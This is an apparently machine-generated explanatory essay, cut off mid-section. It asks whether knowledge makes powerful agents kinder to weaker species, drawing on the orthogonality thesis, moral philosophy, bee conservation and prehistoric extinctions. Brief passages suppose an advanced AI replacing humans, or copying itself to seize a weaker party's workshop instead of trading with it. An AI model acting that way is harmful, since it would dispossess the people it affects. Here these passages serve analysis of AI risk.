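# Does greater knowledge make powerful agents kinder to weaker species?

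## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence?

Over the past few centuries, humans have gained great power over other species and learned which ones are dying out, what is killing them, and what many of them can feel. Moral philosophers have long asked whether such knowledge improves conduct. The question now also interests people who study artificial intelligence (AI), because machines far more capable than humans might relate to humans roughly as humans relate to other animals.

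One common answer is that the more a powerful agent knows, the better it treats weaker beings. The economist Scott Sumner defended a similar view in 2025, in a public conversation with Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. According to *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), a blog post replying to him, Sumner thinks agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that this pattern will continue once AIs are smarter than people.

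Many people seem to share the intuition. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. Most of the studies asked people to rate a machine based on a description, and some asked them to rate a man called Tom. Participants expected the agent to be more moral when it was described as more intelligent, even when intelligence was defined only as skill at reaching one's goals. They expected the smarter agent both to understand moral rules better and to want to behave well. These studies measured people's expectations and don't show whether those expectations are correct.

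### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that enough knowledge makes any agent kind, whatever it originally wanted. Socrates came close to this when he argued that nobody knowingly does wrong. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* calls the AI version of the argument surprisingly common and traces one example to the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents.

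A more modest version of the claim is that knowledge tends to make agents kinder, other things being equal, so exceptions are only weak evidence against it. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes this view. He accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing except paperclips, but he thinks someone would normally have to work to separate intelligence from decent goals to that degree.

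The third, conditional version is that knowledge makes an agent kinder only when something else is already in place, such as a disposition to care, enough wealth that kindness costs little, or a law that binds those who would not be kind voluntarily. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, an online companion to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leans toward this version. It grants that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but treats this as a fact about humans that need not hold for other minds.

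### Restraint without kindness

Knowledge here means true beliefs about the world, including beliefs about what harms other species and what they can feel. Capability means the power to bring about what one wants, whether through intelligence, technology, wealth or numbers. Much of the AI literature uses "intelligence" to mean a form of capability. For example, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts a definition on which intelligence measures how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. So someone who predicts that smarter agents will be gentler may mean agents that know more or agents that achieve their goals more often.

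Restraint means not harming a weaker species when harming it would bring some gain. Kindness means giving weight to a weaker being's interests for its own sake. The two often produce the same behaviour, but the protection of bees shows how to tell them apart.

Consider a grower who could save money by spraying an insecticide and holds back because the spray would kill the bees that pollinate the crop. The grower shows restraint. The motive may be entirely selfish, and official policy has made much of that motive. The White House's *Presidential Memorandum* of June 2014, which ordered a federal strategy for pollinators, opens with the economy and the national diet, and credits honey bees with more than $15 billion a year in added crop value. The strategy that followed in 2015 had as its first goal, in the wording of Iowa State University's *New Steps to Promote Pollinator Health*, to reduce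 honey bee losses "to economically sustainable levels". (Its other goals, on monarch butterflies and pollinator habitat, had no such price attached.)

A selfish reason of this kind may protect only a few species. Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues (2015), in *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument for wild pollinator conservation*, pooled 90 studies covering 1,394 crop fields on five continents. Wild bees added an average of $3,251 per hectare to the value of the crops, about as much as managed honey bees. But about 2% of the bee species known from the regions made almost 80% of the visits to crop flowers. In the four countries with official lists of threatened bees, an average of 44% of bee species were listed, and those species made up 0.3% of the bees that researchers found on crops.

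A farmer who looked after bees only for pollination would look after the common species that visit crops most. Measures such as planting wildflowers and farming organically roughly tripled the numbers of these bees, but most other species would benefit little. A kind farmer would also look after bees that are of no use to him, so the evidence to look for is how people treat those species.

Kindness does not always lead to restraint, either. An agent can give an animal's interests some weight but only a little, and a person may feel sincerely sorry for a chicken and still eat it.

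### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

The best-known argument against the guarantee version is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, an agent could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, which is something the agent wants as an end in itself. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

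If the thesis is true, no amount of intelligence guarantees kindness. Bostrom allows that objective moral facts might exist and might motivate anyone who fully grasped them, but he answers that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. One could therefore accept the thesis and still believe that complete moral understanding guarantees good conduct. This would offer a weaker species little reassurance, because a powerful agent might never acquire that understanding. Armstrong also excludes from the thesis goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to work with. Indifference to animals is neither of these, so the thesis still covers it.

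Bostrom's thesis is compatible with both the tendency version and the conditional version of the claim, because it concerns which agents are possible, and a possible kind of agent can still be rare. Myers and Everett say directly that the thesis allows a positive correlation between intelligence and morality in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who discuss AI often lose sight of this. It describes them moving from "an unfriendly superintelligence could exist" to "one is likely" and then to "intelligence tells us nothing about goals". In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between the two. A reworded poll gave a different result, and both samples were tiny, but the logical point doesn't depend on the polls. How strongly knowledge and kindness go together is an empirical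 question that an argument about possible minds cannot settle.

### Why other species are the usual test case

The obvious source of evidence is an existing relationship between a very powerful agent and much weaker ones. Everitt and colleagues note that when two agents of very different intelligence want incompatible things from the same environment, the more intelligent one typically wins. Humans and other animals have long been in that position. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) bases a proposed test for AI systems on the relationship between humans and animals, in which people domesticate animals, experiment on them, keep them as companions and eat them, mixing care with exploitation.

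The comparison is useful because people have far more power than animals, the gap has grown, and the record is long enough to compare how people treated animals before and after learning something new. Animals also cannot vote, strike, sue or bargain. Weaker groups of humans can do at least some of these things, which gives the strong a selfish reason to treat them decently. People have fewer selfish reasons to treat animals decently, although they have some, as in the case of bees.

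People already cite humans' treatment of other species as evidence, and they draw opposite lessons from it. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, observed that humans could exterminate all chimpanzees and have instead made protected zones for them. In another interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* reports, he warned that humans, once they became much smarter than other primates, pushed them into "a very small habitat". He was describing the same animals against different baselines, extermination in the first remark and their former range in the second. Without prior agreement on what to measure, the same record can be used to support either lesson.

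The test case also has serious weaknesses. There is only one dominant species, so any pattern in its behaviour may be a quirk of a social mammal and not a rule about powerful agents. There is no control group, such as a second Earth where people acquired ships, guns and ploughs but never learned ecology. Knowledge grew alongside wealth, population and technology, so it is hard to tell which of them caused an improvement or a loss.

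*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* tries to separate two of these, using cats and chickens as examples. It gives the impression that growing human intelligence has not made the treatment of such animals more ethical, while growing wealth has done so weakly. It says most people know about the ethical objections to factory-farmed chicken but still respond mainly to the price. The post gives no figures, so this is a hunch, but it does suggest the right kind of comparison, which is to hold knowledge constant and see whether the treatment of animals changes with wealth.

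The same post raises a problem with the common description of moral progress as a widening of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society counts. People judge the widening by the standards they hold today, and by those standards a passing fashion would look like progress too. Counting living animals and surviving species avoids part of this problem, because whether a species still exists doesn't depend on anyone's moral standards.

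### Four measures

The simplest measure is total harm, meaning how many animals or species people destroy, or how much suffering they cause, in a given period. Harm per unit of power divides that total by a stand-in for capability, such as energy use, economic output or the number of people. The result depends on which stand-in is used and on how many vulnerable species remain, because this ratio also falls when the most vulnerable species have already gone.

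Harm is done knowingly when the agent understood the consequences and went ahead. A raw count of such harm is misleading because, once people learn that a practice kills birds, every later death from it is a knowing one, even if nobody behaves worse than before. The better measure is how often those who know go ahead anyway. Resources given up for other species are the net sacrifice of money, land or convenience, so a flower strip that pays for itself in pollination does not count.

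The three versions lead to different expectations on each measure.

| Measure | Knowledge guarantees kindness | Knowledge tends to increase kindness | Knowledge helps only under other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Falls once the facts are widely known | May rise or fall, but stays below what the same power would have done with less knowledge | Falls only where the conditions hold |
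| Harm per unit of power | Falls towards zero | Falls in most places as knowledge grows | Differs widely among equally informed people |
| Harm done knowingly | Stops | Becomes less common, with exceptions | Continues wherever harm pays and nothing else prevents it |
| Resources given up | Rise to whatever protection costs | Rise as a share of wealth | Follow wealth, law or fondness for particular species |

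On a fair reading of the guarantee, one well-documented owner who understood exactly what would happen to a species, and destroyed it for profit, is a counterexample. A defender can always reply that people do not yet know enough, but then nothing in human history could count against the guarantee, and it would be useless for predicting that history. The tendency version could still be true even if there were many such owners. Evidence against it would come from a comparison in which people learn a great deal, their circumstances otherwise stay the same, and they go on as before. All three versions may also be wrong, and knowledge may mostly help whoever is doing the harm, for example by showing hunters where the last animals live.

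The measures can diverge widely, as in this invented case. Suppose settlers arrive on an island with 100,000 flightless birds. They have 100 units of power, meaning tools, labour and cleared land, and each unit results in the deaths of 10 birds a year, or 1,000 in total. The flock can replace up to 1,500 a year, so its size holds steady. The settlers have never counted the birds and don't know how they are affecting them.

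A century later their descendants have 2,000 units of power. They have studied the birds and grown fond of them. They farm more carefully, so harm per unit of power has fallen by 80%, to 2 birds a year. They also devote 20 units, 1% of their power, to a reserve, whereas the first settlers gave up nothing. Yet they now kill 4,000 birds a year, and they know this because they keep a census. The flock can replace at most 1,500 of those birds, so it shrinks by at least 2,500 a year and is gone within 40 years.

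Total harm equals power multiplied by harm per unit of power. The settlers' power grew twentyfold while their harm per unit fell fivefold, so total harm quadrupled. To get back to 1,000 deaths a year, they would have had to cut the toll to half a bird per unit of power.

Somebody judging the settlers' character could reasonably call them kinder than their ancestors because of the lower rate and the reserve. But the birds' survival depends on the total number killed. A population survives if births keep up with deaths, and how many more birds the settlers could have killed doesn't affect that balance.

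## Why might greater knowledge make an agent kinder, and why might it not?

The hope that knowledge leads to kindness is much older than AI, and two of its best-known Victorian versions ended with kindness to animals. In *History of European Morals* (1869), the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky described human concern as a circle that starts with the family and grows to include a class, a nation, all of humanity and finally animals. He attributed much of this growth to imagination. He thought that as people got better at picturing lives unlike their own, they saw how much circumstances shape character, and their old hatreds softened. But he also thought that societies lost some heroism and reverence as they gained compassion, and he doubted that any large society improves without losing something.

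Charles Darwin made a similar argument in *The Descent of Man* (1871). As small tribes join into larger communities, he wrote, each person can see by very simple reasoning that they should extend their sympathy to the whole nation, including strangers. After that, only an "artificial barrier" stops it from extending to all nations and races. Sympathy for animals is among the last to develop. Darwin thought it arose incidentally as people's sympathies grew more tender and widespread, and that a few people then spread it by teaching and example. His evidence was poor. He ranked peoples from "savage" to "civilised" using travellers' reports and the prejudices of his day, along with his own impression that the idea of kindness to animals was new to most of the gauchos he had met in South America.

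Darwin held that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed far enough. The kind of conscience would depend on the instincts. If people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. On this view, intelligence extends the instincts an animal already has, so it widens sympathy only in animals that have some to begin with.

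In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason discovers what exists and what causes what, but cannot by itself produce a desire. It serves whatever passions a person already has. Someone who hates causing pain may give up eating octopus on learning that octopuses can suffer, while someone who doesn't care can learn the same fact and carry on eating it.

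Scott Aaronson has objected that if goals and knowledge were independent in practice, nobody could regard education as a means of moral improvement. A commenter on *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies with the case of a child who steals without realising that stealing hurts anyone. Learning this changes what the child does because the child already dislikes hurting people. The same lesson would not change a psychopath. A dim agent that wanted only to make paperclips would also "improve", by its own standards, by studying under a clever one. The reply accounts for much of what education does, but it doesn't explain how the child came to dislike hurting people. Upbringing probably plays a part in that, and it involves much more than supplying facts.

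### From justifying oneself to counting everyone

The philosopher Peter Singer tried to give reason a larger role. His book *The Expanding Circle* (1981) takes its title from Lecky's image, and its central argument begins with a member of a tribe who takes more than an equal share of the meat. When the others object, "Because I wanted it" will not persuade them. To justify the larger share to the whole group, the member has to give a reason that would hold for anyone in the same position, such as having done most of the hunting. Anyone who argues this way has conceded that their own interests don't count for more than the similar interests of other members just because they are their own.

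Singer then applies the same demand to groups. "Because they are not from our tribe" is no better a reason than "because it is me", since outsiders can say the same about us. He argues that there is no defensible place to stop widening the circle of moral concern until it includes every being with interests, and therefore every animal that can suffer. He compares reasoning to an escalator because a person who steps on for one purpose may be carried further than they meant to go.

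The argument explains how people who began by defending themselves to their neighbours could end up worrying about hens. But social pressure drives only the first step. The hunter has to justify himself to the rest of the tribe because they can refuse to share with him next time, and a hen can't put that kind of pressure on a farmer. Only the wish to be consistent gives people a reason to consider beings who can't object, and they can easily satisfy that wish by finding a principle that sounds impartial but favours them, such as that only beings who can reason count.

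People can reason carefully and impartially and still leave animals out. John Rawls asked people to choose a society's rules without knowing which position in it they would occupy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, observes that people who try this rarely consider that they might be a cow. Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, makes the same point about robots, arguing that a world where everybody has robot servants stops looking wonderful if the chooser has a high chance of being one of the servants.

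### Cooperation, and who gets left out of it

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall offers a different reason for hope, which is that agents benefit from acting morally.

1. Groups whose members cooperate do better than groups whose members cheat one another.
2. Moral codes make people cooperate when cheating would be in their immediate interest.
3. More intelligent agents understand these benefits better and look further ahead.
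4. So more intelligent agents will tend to be more moral.

Hall argues that moral codes evolved much as languages did. Rules appeared more or less at random, and societies with useful ones grew, conquered their neighbours or attracted imitators. Groups that merged their codes also gained in trade and security, which created pressure to include more people. In a later chapter, hosted on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Hall points out that human genes have barely changed in forty thousand years, yet people have gone from tribes of a few hundred in near-constant war to peaceful societies that span continents. He concludes that people got better mostly because they got smarter. But he also calls the twentieth century the "Genocide Century" and notes that as *Homo sapiens* spread across the globe, its nearest relatives were exterminated.

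Chess gives the third premise some support. In a talk with the same title as his 2000 paper, Hall describes early programs that looked only a few moves ahead, so they would take a pawn with the queen and lose the queen on the next move. Cheating a trading partner can be the same kind of mistake, and an agent that plans further ahead will make it less often.

Hall also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In his example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while a neighbour, Joe, can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys. They then swap 12 widgets for the 8 doohickeys. The skilled worker ends up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone.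 Joe gets 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours to make.

This shows that trading with Joe beats ignoring him, but not that it beats taking his workshop. Suppose the skilled worker is a machine that could easily put a copy of itself in Joe's place. The two machines would have sixteen hours a day between them. They would need two hours to make the 8 doohickeys and could make 112 widgets in the other fourteen, which is 60 more than the machine had after trading with Joe. The trade saves the machine half an hour a day, and taking the workshop would gain it another seven and a half hours. Many wild animals are in a worse position than Joe, because they have nothing to sell and live on land that people can farm.

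Hendrycks generalises the point by going through the ways cooperation evolves. Reciprocity means helping those who will probably return the favour, and people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them. Under a rule the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964, kin selection favours helping when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two parties, *b* is how much the recipient gains and *c* is how much the helper loses. Between members of different species, *r* is effectively zero, so no benefit to the other animal is large enough. Competition between groups can favour generosity within each group, but it also favours hostility towards outsiders, as in chimpanzees. All of these processes can make powerful agents kind to each other without making them kinder to a species that is weak, unrelated and of no use to them.

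Hall's own theory has the same limit. He expects pressure towards inclusiveness only where opposing forces, such as competition for resources, are not too strong. People and wild animals compete for land almost everywhere people live.

*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a blog post replying to Scott Sumner, splits his extrapolation from human history into two claims. The first is that the world will be dominated by agents who cooperate, partly because their ethics are at least as advanced as ours. The second is that these agents will cooperate with humans. The post gives the first claim a probability above 90%, since growing wealth and longer lives are fairly objective signs of successful cooperation, and the pattern may go back to the single cells that joined to form the first many-celled organisms. It expresses much less confidence in the second claim.

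The example of the cells illustrates both halves of the reply. A lion's cells cooperate on an enormous scale, but their cooperation does not benefit the antelopes it hunts.

For the second claim, the post suggests that entry into the moral circle has depended mostly on costs and benefits, and to a modest degree on principled altruism. It adds that inclusion might not be pleasant. Parents now restrict children's freedom to roam much more than they used to, and the post compares these children to zoo animals whose keepers put safety ahead of happiness. A weak species could get similar care.

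A follow-up post, *further thoughts on ai ethics* (2025), proposes two forces behind growing concern for animals. As people get richer, they have less need of animals as cheap resources for raising their children. And as they leave small towns and deal with more strangers, they have more reason to show that they are generally cooperative, which they can do by being good to animals. Kindness to a dog signals this well because the dog visibly responds and other people notice, but kindness to an octopus signals it poorly. The post offers no data, and separating the effect of knowledge from that of wealth requires psychological and cross-country comparisons. But if signalling matters as much as the post suggests, people would care most about the animals whose treatment impresses others, and could neglect animals that suffer just as much out of sight.

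### Whether understanding pain stops an agent from causing it

The philosopher David Pearce argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that an agent with complete understanding of other minds would not wantonly hurt them, even if they had nothing to offer it. He starts from the idea that fully understanding another being requires representing its experiences as well as its behaviour. In his view, fully representing a pain means feeling it much as the sufferer does, and nobody wantonly inflicts a pain that they feel as their own. His model for this is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see somebody else being touched.

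Pearce raises the objection that some sociopaths score well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He answers that their knowledge is incomplete because they don't grasp what the pain is like. He thinks ordinary people have a milder form of the same gap, and that natural selection favoured it because creatures that put themselves at the centre of the world left more offspring.

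Sumner seems to share part of this view. According to *further thoughts on ai ethics*, his position implies that psychopaths can't empathise because their thinking lacks something. The post replies that experts believe psychopaths can empathise but usually don't, unless it serves their goals or someone prompts them to. If so, an agent can have the ability to understand another's feelings without habitually using it. The post's source for this expert opinion is an answer from an AI search engine, which is weak support for a claim so important to this question.

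A second difficulty is that an agent may not model other minds the way it models itself. In a comment below Pearce's essay, G. Gordon Worley III argues that Pearce's reasoning works only for minds that use the same machinery for both. A mind built differently could feel nothing while predicting exactly when an animal would scream. A respondent in the thread largely grants this, saying that an unfeeling AI could still take over the world but would not count as having "full-spectrum" intelligence.

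That reply preserves Pearce's conclusion by making it nearly true by definition, since any agent that knowingly hurts others is judged not to have understood them fully, however much it can predict or control. Pearce requires much more than knowledge in the ordinary sense of true beliefs. A slaughterhouse vet can have accurate beliefs about what a pig feels without feeling it, and science supplies beliefs of that kind. Pearce may still be right that vivid understanding makes cruelty harder. Even then, those it is meant to help might not like the result, since he allows that a benevolent superintelligence could rebuild a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel".

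### What moral facts would have to do

An argument that enough knowledge makes *any* agent kind can't rely on sympathy or profit. The usual argument is based on the idea that morality is something to discover.

1. It is a fact that harming weaker beings for one's own gain is wrong.
2. An agent that knows enough will know this fact.
3. An agent that knows this fact will have some motive to act on it.
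4. That motive will outweigh what the agent would gain from doing harm.
5. So an agent that knows enough will not harm weaker beings for gain.

The argument fails if either moral realism or motivational internalism is false. The first premise depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anybody thinks. If realism is false, an agent could know everything about a hen, including how it feels in a cage, and there would be no further moral truth to learn. The third premise depends on motivational internalism, the view that judging an act to be wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If internalism is false, an agent could know that caging the hen is wrong and still have no motive to avoid doing it.

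The two views together are still not enough. *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues from moral realism, and one sympathetic commenter worries about the second premise: an AI that cannot experience pleasure or suffering may have no access to the moral facts. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because most internalists claim only that moral judgement supplies *some* motive, and people often act against their own judgement when enough money is at stake. (Whether even a very slight concern might be enough to save the weak, if the strong are rich enough, is a separate dispute.)

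Bostrom uses these gaps to defend the orthogonality thesis. If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate, that directly supports the thesis. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produced. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it. Or it might have nothing that works like human beliefs and desires.

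Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom replies that he could still be intelligent, since he could be superb at planning. A person who minds every animal's pain except a hen's has a similar gap in their concern, and it needn't make them any worse at running a farm.

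Hendrycks finds a further assumption inside the first premise. He says that anyone who trusts superior reasoning to make AIs safe must believe three things:

- Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
- The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
- AIs that know about morality will base their decisions on it and not on other considerations.

People often miss the middle condition because they tend to assume that the true morality will favor them. Hendrycks points out that a utilitarian AI, which aims to maximize total pleasure, might replace humans with beings that produce more pleasure from the same space and energy. A Kantian AI would respect beings that can reason but might do little for their welfare.

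Replacing "humans" with "animals" makes the condition harder to meet. The Kantian rule would not protect most animals for their own sake, because they don't reason in the required sense. The utilitarian rule would count their pleasures and pains, but would not specially protect a rare species if a common one could be happier on the same land.

Sumner avoids moral realism in its usual form. He follows the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that moral claims can be true only in a weak sense that depends on a society and its history. He still expects wiser agents to correct moral mistakes, and he suggests that an AI built by Nazis but not aligned with their values would empathise with Jews more than an aligned one would. *further thoughts on ai ethics* calls this partly right but says it probably depends on contradictions within the Nazi moral system. A better-informed agent can correct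 a moral code that contradicts itself or relies on false beliefs, but plain indifference to fish contains no contradiction to correct.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel grants that Bostrom's thesis may be true "in principle" but asks who cares, since he is more interested in what is likely. He proposes an Interdependency Thesis, that intelligence and goals are closely related in practice, so a superintelligence would be very unlikely to have a stupid goal such as calculating the digits of pi. If someone gave it such a goal, he thinks it would probably end up pursuing a less idiotic one.

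Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, asks why greater knowledge would make an agent change its goals. A planner judges a change of goals by its current goals, so the change usually looks like a loss. A commenter adds that pi is a bad example of a goal that a clever agent would give up, because some very clever people happily devote their lives to it.

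Bostrom lists exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals, and two of them could lead to kindness. An agent might already want to become more compassionate, or it might change its goals so that others will trust it enough to deal with it. The first requires the agent to have some kindness already. The second benefits only those whose trust is worth having, so it doesn't help a hen, whose trust a powerful agent doesn't need.

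Goertzel admits that his intuition goes further than his arguments. He says he can rationally defend only the claim that the system he was building *might* turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. His later proposals, in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, are also conditional. He proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values sincerely if people teach it interactively as it develops. He also proposes that an AI that starts with human-like values and then modifies itself will end up with roughly the values humans would have if they made themselves smarter. Both proposals start from human values, including whatever place those values give other species.

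Defenders of orthogonality have not settled the practical question either. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung says that most of his case for the orthogonality thesis consists of answers to objections, not direct evidence.

### Values that come with an evolved mind

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives Goertzel's idea a biological basis, arguing that real intelligence cannot be separated from values because values determine what is worth thinking about. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than any computer could ever check. The world outside chess is far more complicated. An animal copes by ignoring nearly everything except what has mattered to its survival. For example, a bitter taste makes it spit out a berry before the poison can harm it. Heylighen concludes that knowledge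 and values evolved together, and that a pure intelligence to which anyone could attach any goal is unrealistic.

If knowledge carries values, as Heylighen argues, it matters whose interests those values serve. He says that the values of evolved creatures serve survival and reproduction, and that natural selection promotes selfishness. At the most basic level, an organism cares about itself and its offspring and treats others as rivals. One of his examples is the bat, which uses echolocation to tell apart insects to approach, obstacles to avoid and empty space. The bat's knowledge of moths is value-laden, but the bat values them as food. Human hunters have often known their prey in great detail for the same reason.

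Heylighen's point rules out intelligence with no values, but it doesn't show that those values are kind, so extending it to care for other species requires a further premise. More hopefully, he observes that evolved minds have many competing values, and that this competition tends to moderate extreme choices. He notes that people sometimes put themselves first and sometimes care about others, "or even about saving animals or nature". That moderation helps another species only if at least one of the competing values favours it.

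Heylighen expects language models to pick up human values along with human knowledge, because they learn both from human writing. By the same reasoning, they would pick up ordinary human attitudes to chickens as well as to murder.

Darwin's word "incidentally" suggests that concern for animals is a by-product of feelings that evolved for other purposes. If so, people should feel it most easily for animals that resemble children or companions, and learning more about an animal should help that animal most when people already have those feelings towards it. A discovery about the minds of dogs would then change behaviour more readily than an equally well-supported discovery about the minds of fish.

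## What did people do before and after they learned that species can die out?

Most of the world's largest land animals died out long before anyone had a theory of extinction. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. By the year 1000 only 11 were left, including three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros and the common hippopotamus. Researchers have argued for more than two centuries about what killed the rest, and the two serious candidates are people and the climate.

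Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the main cause of the losses, which came at different times in different places. In regions where no earlier human relatives had lived, the well-dated losses happened around the time *Homo sapiens* arrived or later. Losses were mildest in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived alongside human ancestors for longest. Earlier ice ages had equally severe climate swings but did not wipe out the large animals. Elephants or their relatives had lived in Europe for about 18 million years, through all of those swings, before they disappeared. The evidence is incomplete for Australia and New Guinea, where archaeologists have so far found no sites where people killed these animals.

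The Americas have many such sites. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* reports that Ben Potter, James Chatters and their team examined animal bones from 50 early sites between Alaska and South America. They estimated that mammoths, giant ground sloths and other huge plant-eaters supplied 83% to 88% of the people's food, although these animals were rare. Extinctions followed the hunters south. Mammoths and horses were gone from Alaska by about 13,300 years ago, and the last giant sloths died out in South America about 11,600 years ago. Potter calls this a strong circumstantial case for hunting as a major cause of the extinctions, with climate change making them worse.

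Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reached a different conclusion for North America. They roughly estimated the numbers of people and large animals in each period by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. Large animals declined as temperatures fell between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, and the study found no relationship between their numbers and those of humans. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had used the same records and linked three cases to hunting and five to climate. Stewart and colleagues object that the earlier method mistook uncertainty about dates for real changes in population.

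Their own method is also limited, because the number of people is a poor measure of how much they hunted. A small band that specialises in mammoths can do more damage than a large one that eats rabbits. Svenning and colleagues add that the climate was always changing, so anyone who looks at a short enough period is likely to find a change that coincides with the extinctions. People were probably the main cause worldwide, but it is still unclear how much the climate contributed in North America.

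The hunters may never have noticed the decline. Suppose a region has 10,000 mammoths and hunting shrinks the population by 0.5% a year. After thirty years, about as long as one person might hunt, about 8,600 are left, and a good or bad season could easily hide the difference. After a thousand years, fewer than 70 are left.

These people knew where mammoths went and how to kill them. Mat Wooller, one of Potter's co-authors, says they used their knowledge of mammoths to spread across two continents without first having to learn each local ecosystem. But they probably had no way of knowing how many mammoths were left.

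### Islands

New Zealand's moa were giant flightless birds, and their case is clearer because people reached the islands so recently. *Vital evidence* places the first settlement by Polynesians, the ancestors of the Māori, in the middle to late thirteenth century. By the middle of the fifteenth century, moa had disappeared from the North Island, and the last ones on the South Island died out soon after. The settlers hunted the birds, and *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* adds that the settlers' arrival brought widespread deforestation.

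Something similar happened across the Pacific. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that the world has lost 1,300 to 1,500 bird species since the Late Pleistocene, 61% of them (roughly 800 to 900) in the Pacific. An older estimate in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* put the loss from Pacific islands at around 2,000. Both figures include many birds whose bones nobody has found. The newer paper also describes a great wave of extinctions around the year 1300, but the timing depends partly on its assumption that, in nearly every island group, 75% of the extinctions known from fossils happened within 200 years of people arriving. That assumption is based on roughly what happened in New Zealand.

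Māori noticed that the moa had gone. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* examines ancestral sayings that mention animals. The most common word in them is "food", and large birds appear more often than small ones. Some sayings use the loss of the moa as an image of disappearance, and people later used that image to express fears that Māori themselves would die out. So people could understand and grieve over a local extinction without a general science of extinction. The sayings don't show whether anyone foresaw the loss while some moa were still alive.

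Many Indigenous societies also developed rules that limited hunting and fishing. A Māori *rāhui*, for instance, temporarily closes a place or resource, often so that it can recover. Modern evidence suggests that Indigenous management can work at least as well as official reserves. *Vertebrate biodiversity on indigenous-managed lands in Australia, Brazil, and Canada equals that in protected areas* (Schuster et al., 2019) found slightly more vertebrate species on Indigenous-managed land than in the countries' protected areas. This comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to management, since the lands may have differed to begin with. On islands, people may also look more careful than they are because the most vulnerable species have already died out and those that remain are harder to exterminate.

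*Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* points out that many birds that had survived centuries of Polynesian settlement died out after Europeans arrived with better ships, guns and more knowledge of natural history. The early losses show that people who lacked scientific knowledge did not hold back, but they can't show whether people would have held back if they had known more. Answering that requires cases from after people learned that species can die out.

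### From Cuvier's elephants to the last great auks

In the eighteenth century, a naturalist who dug up the bones of an unknown animal could suppose that it was still alive somewhere. Thomas Jefferson thought that no species had ever died out, and he included the mammoth in a list of American animals. In 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared the teeth and jaws of living and fossil elephants. He showed that African and Indian elephants were separate species and that the Siberian mammoth differed from both. As people explored more of the world, it became harder to believe that such a large animal had escaped notice, and within a few decades most naturalists accepted extinction as a fact.

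Cuvier blamed extinctions on ancient catastrophes, so people could accept his argument without feeling responsible. His colleague Jean-Baptiste Lamarck doubted that nature destroyed species, but in 1809 he made an exception for large land animals, which people might have exterminated. The geologist Charles Lyell, who understood the facts unusually well for his time, went further in the second volume of his *Principles of Geology* (1832). He described how people drive out other species as they spread, and he used those facts to excuse the damage. He wrote that "we have no reason to repine at the havoc committed", because every species that spreads does the same to others.

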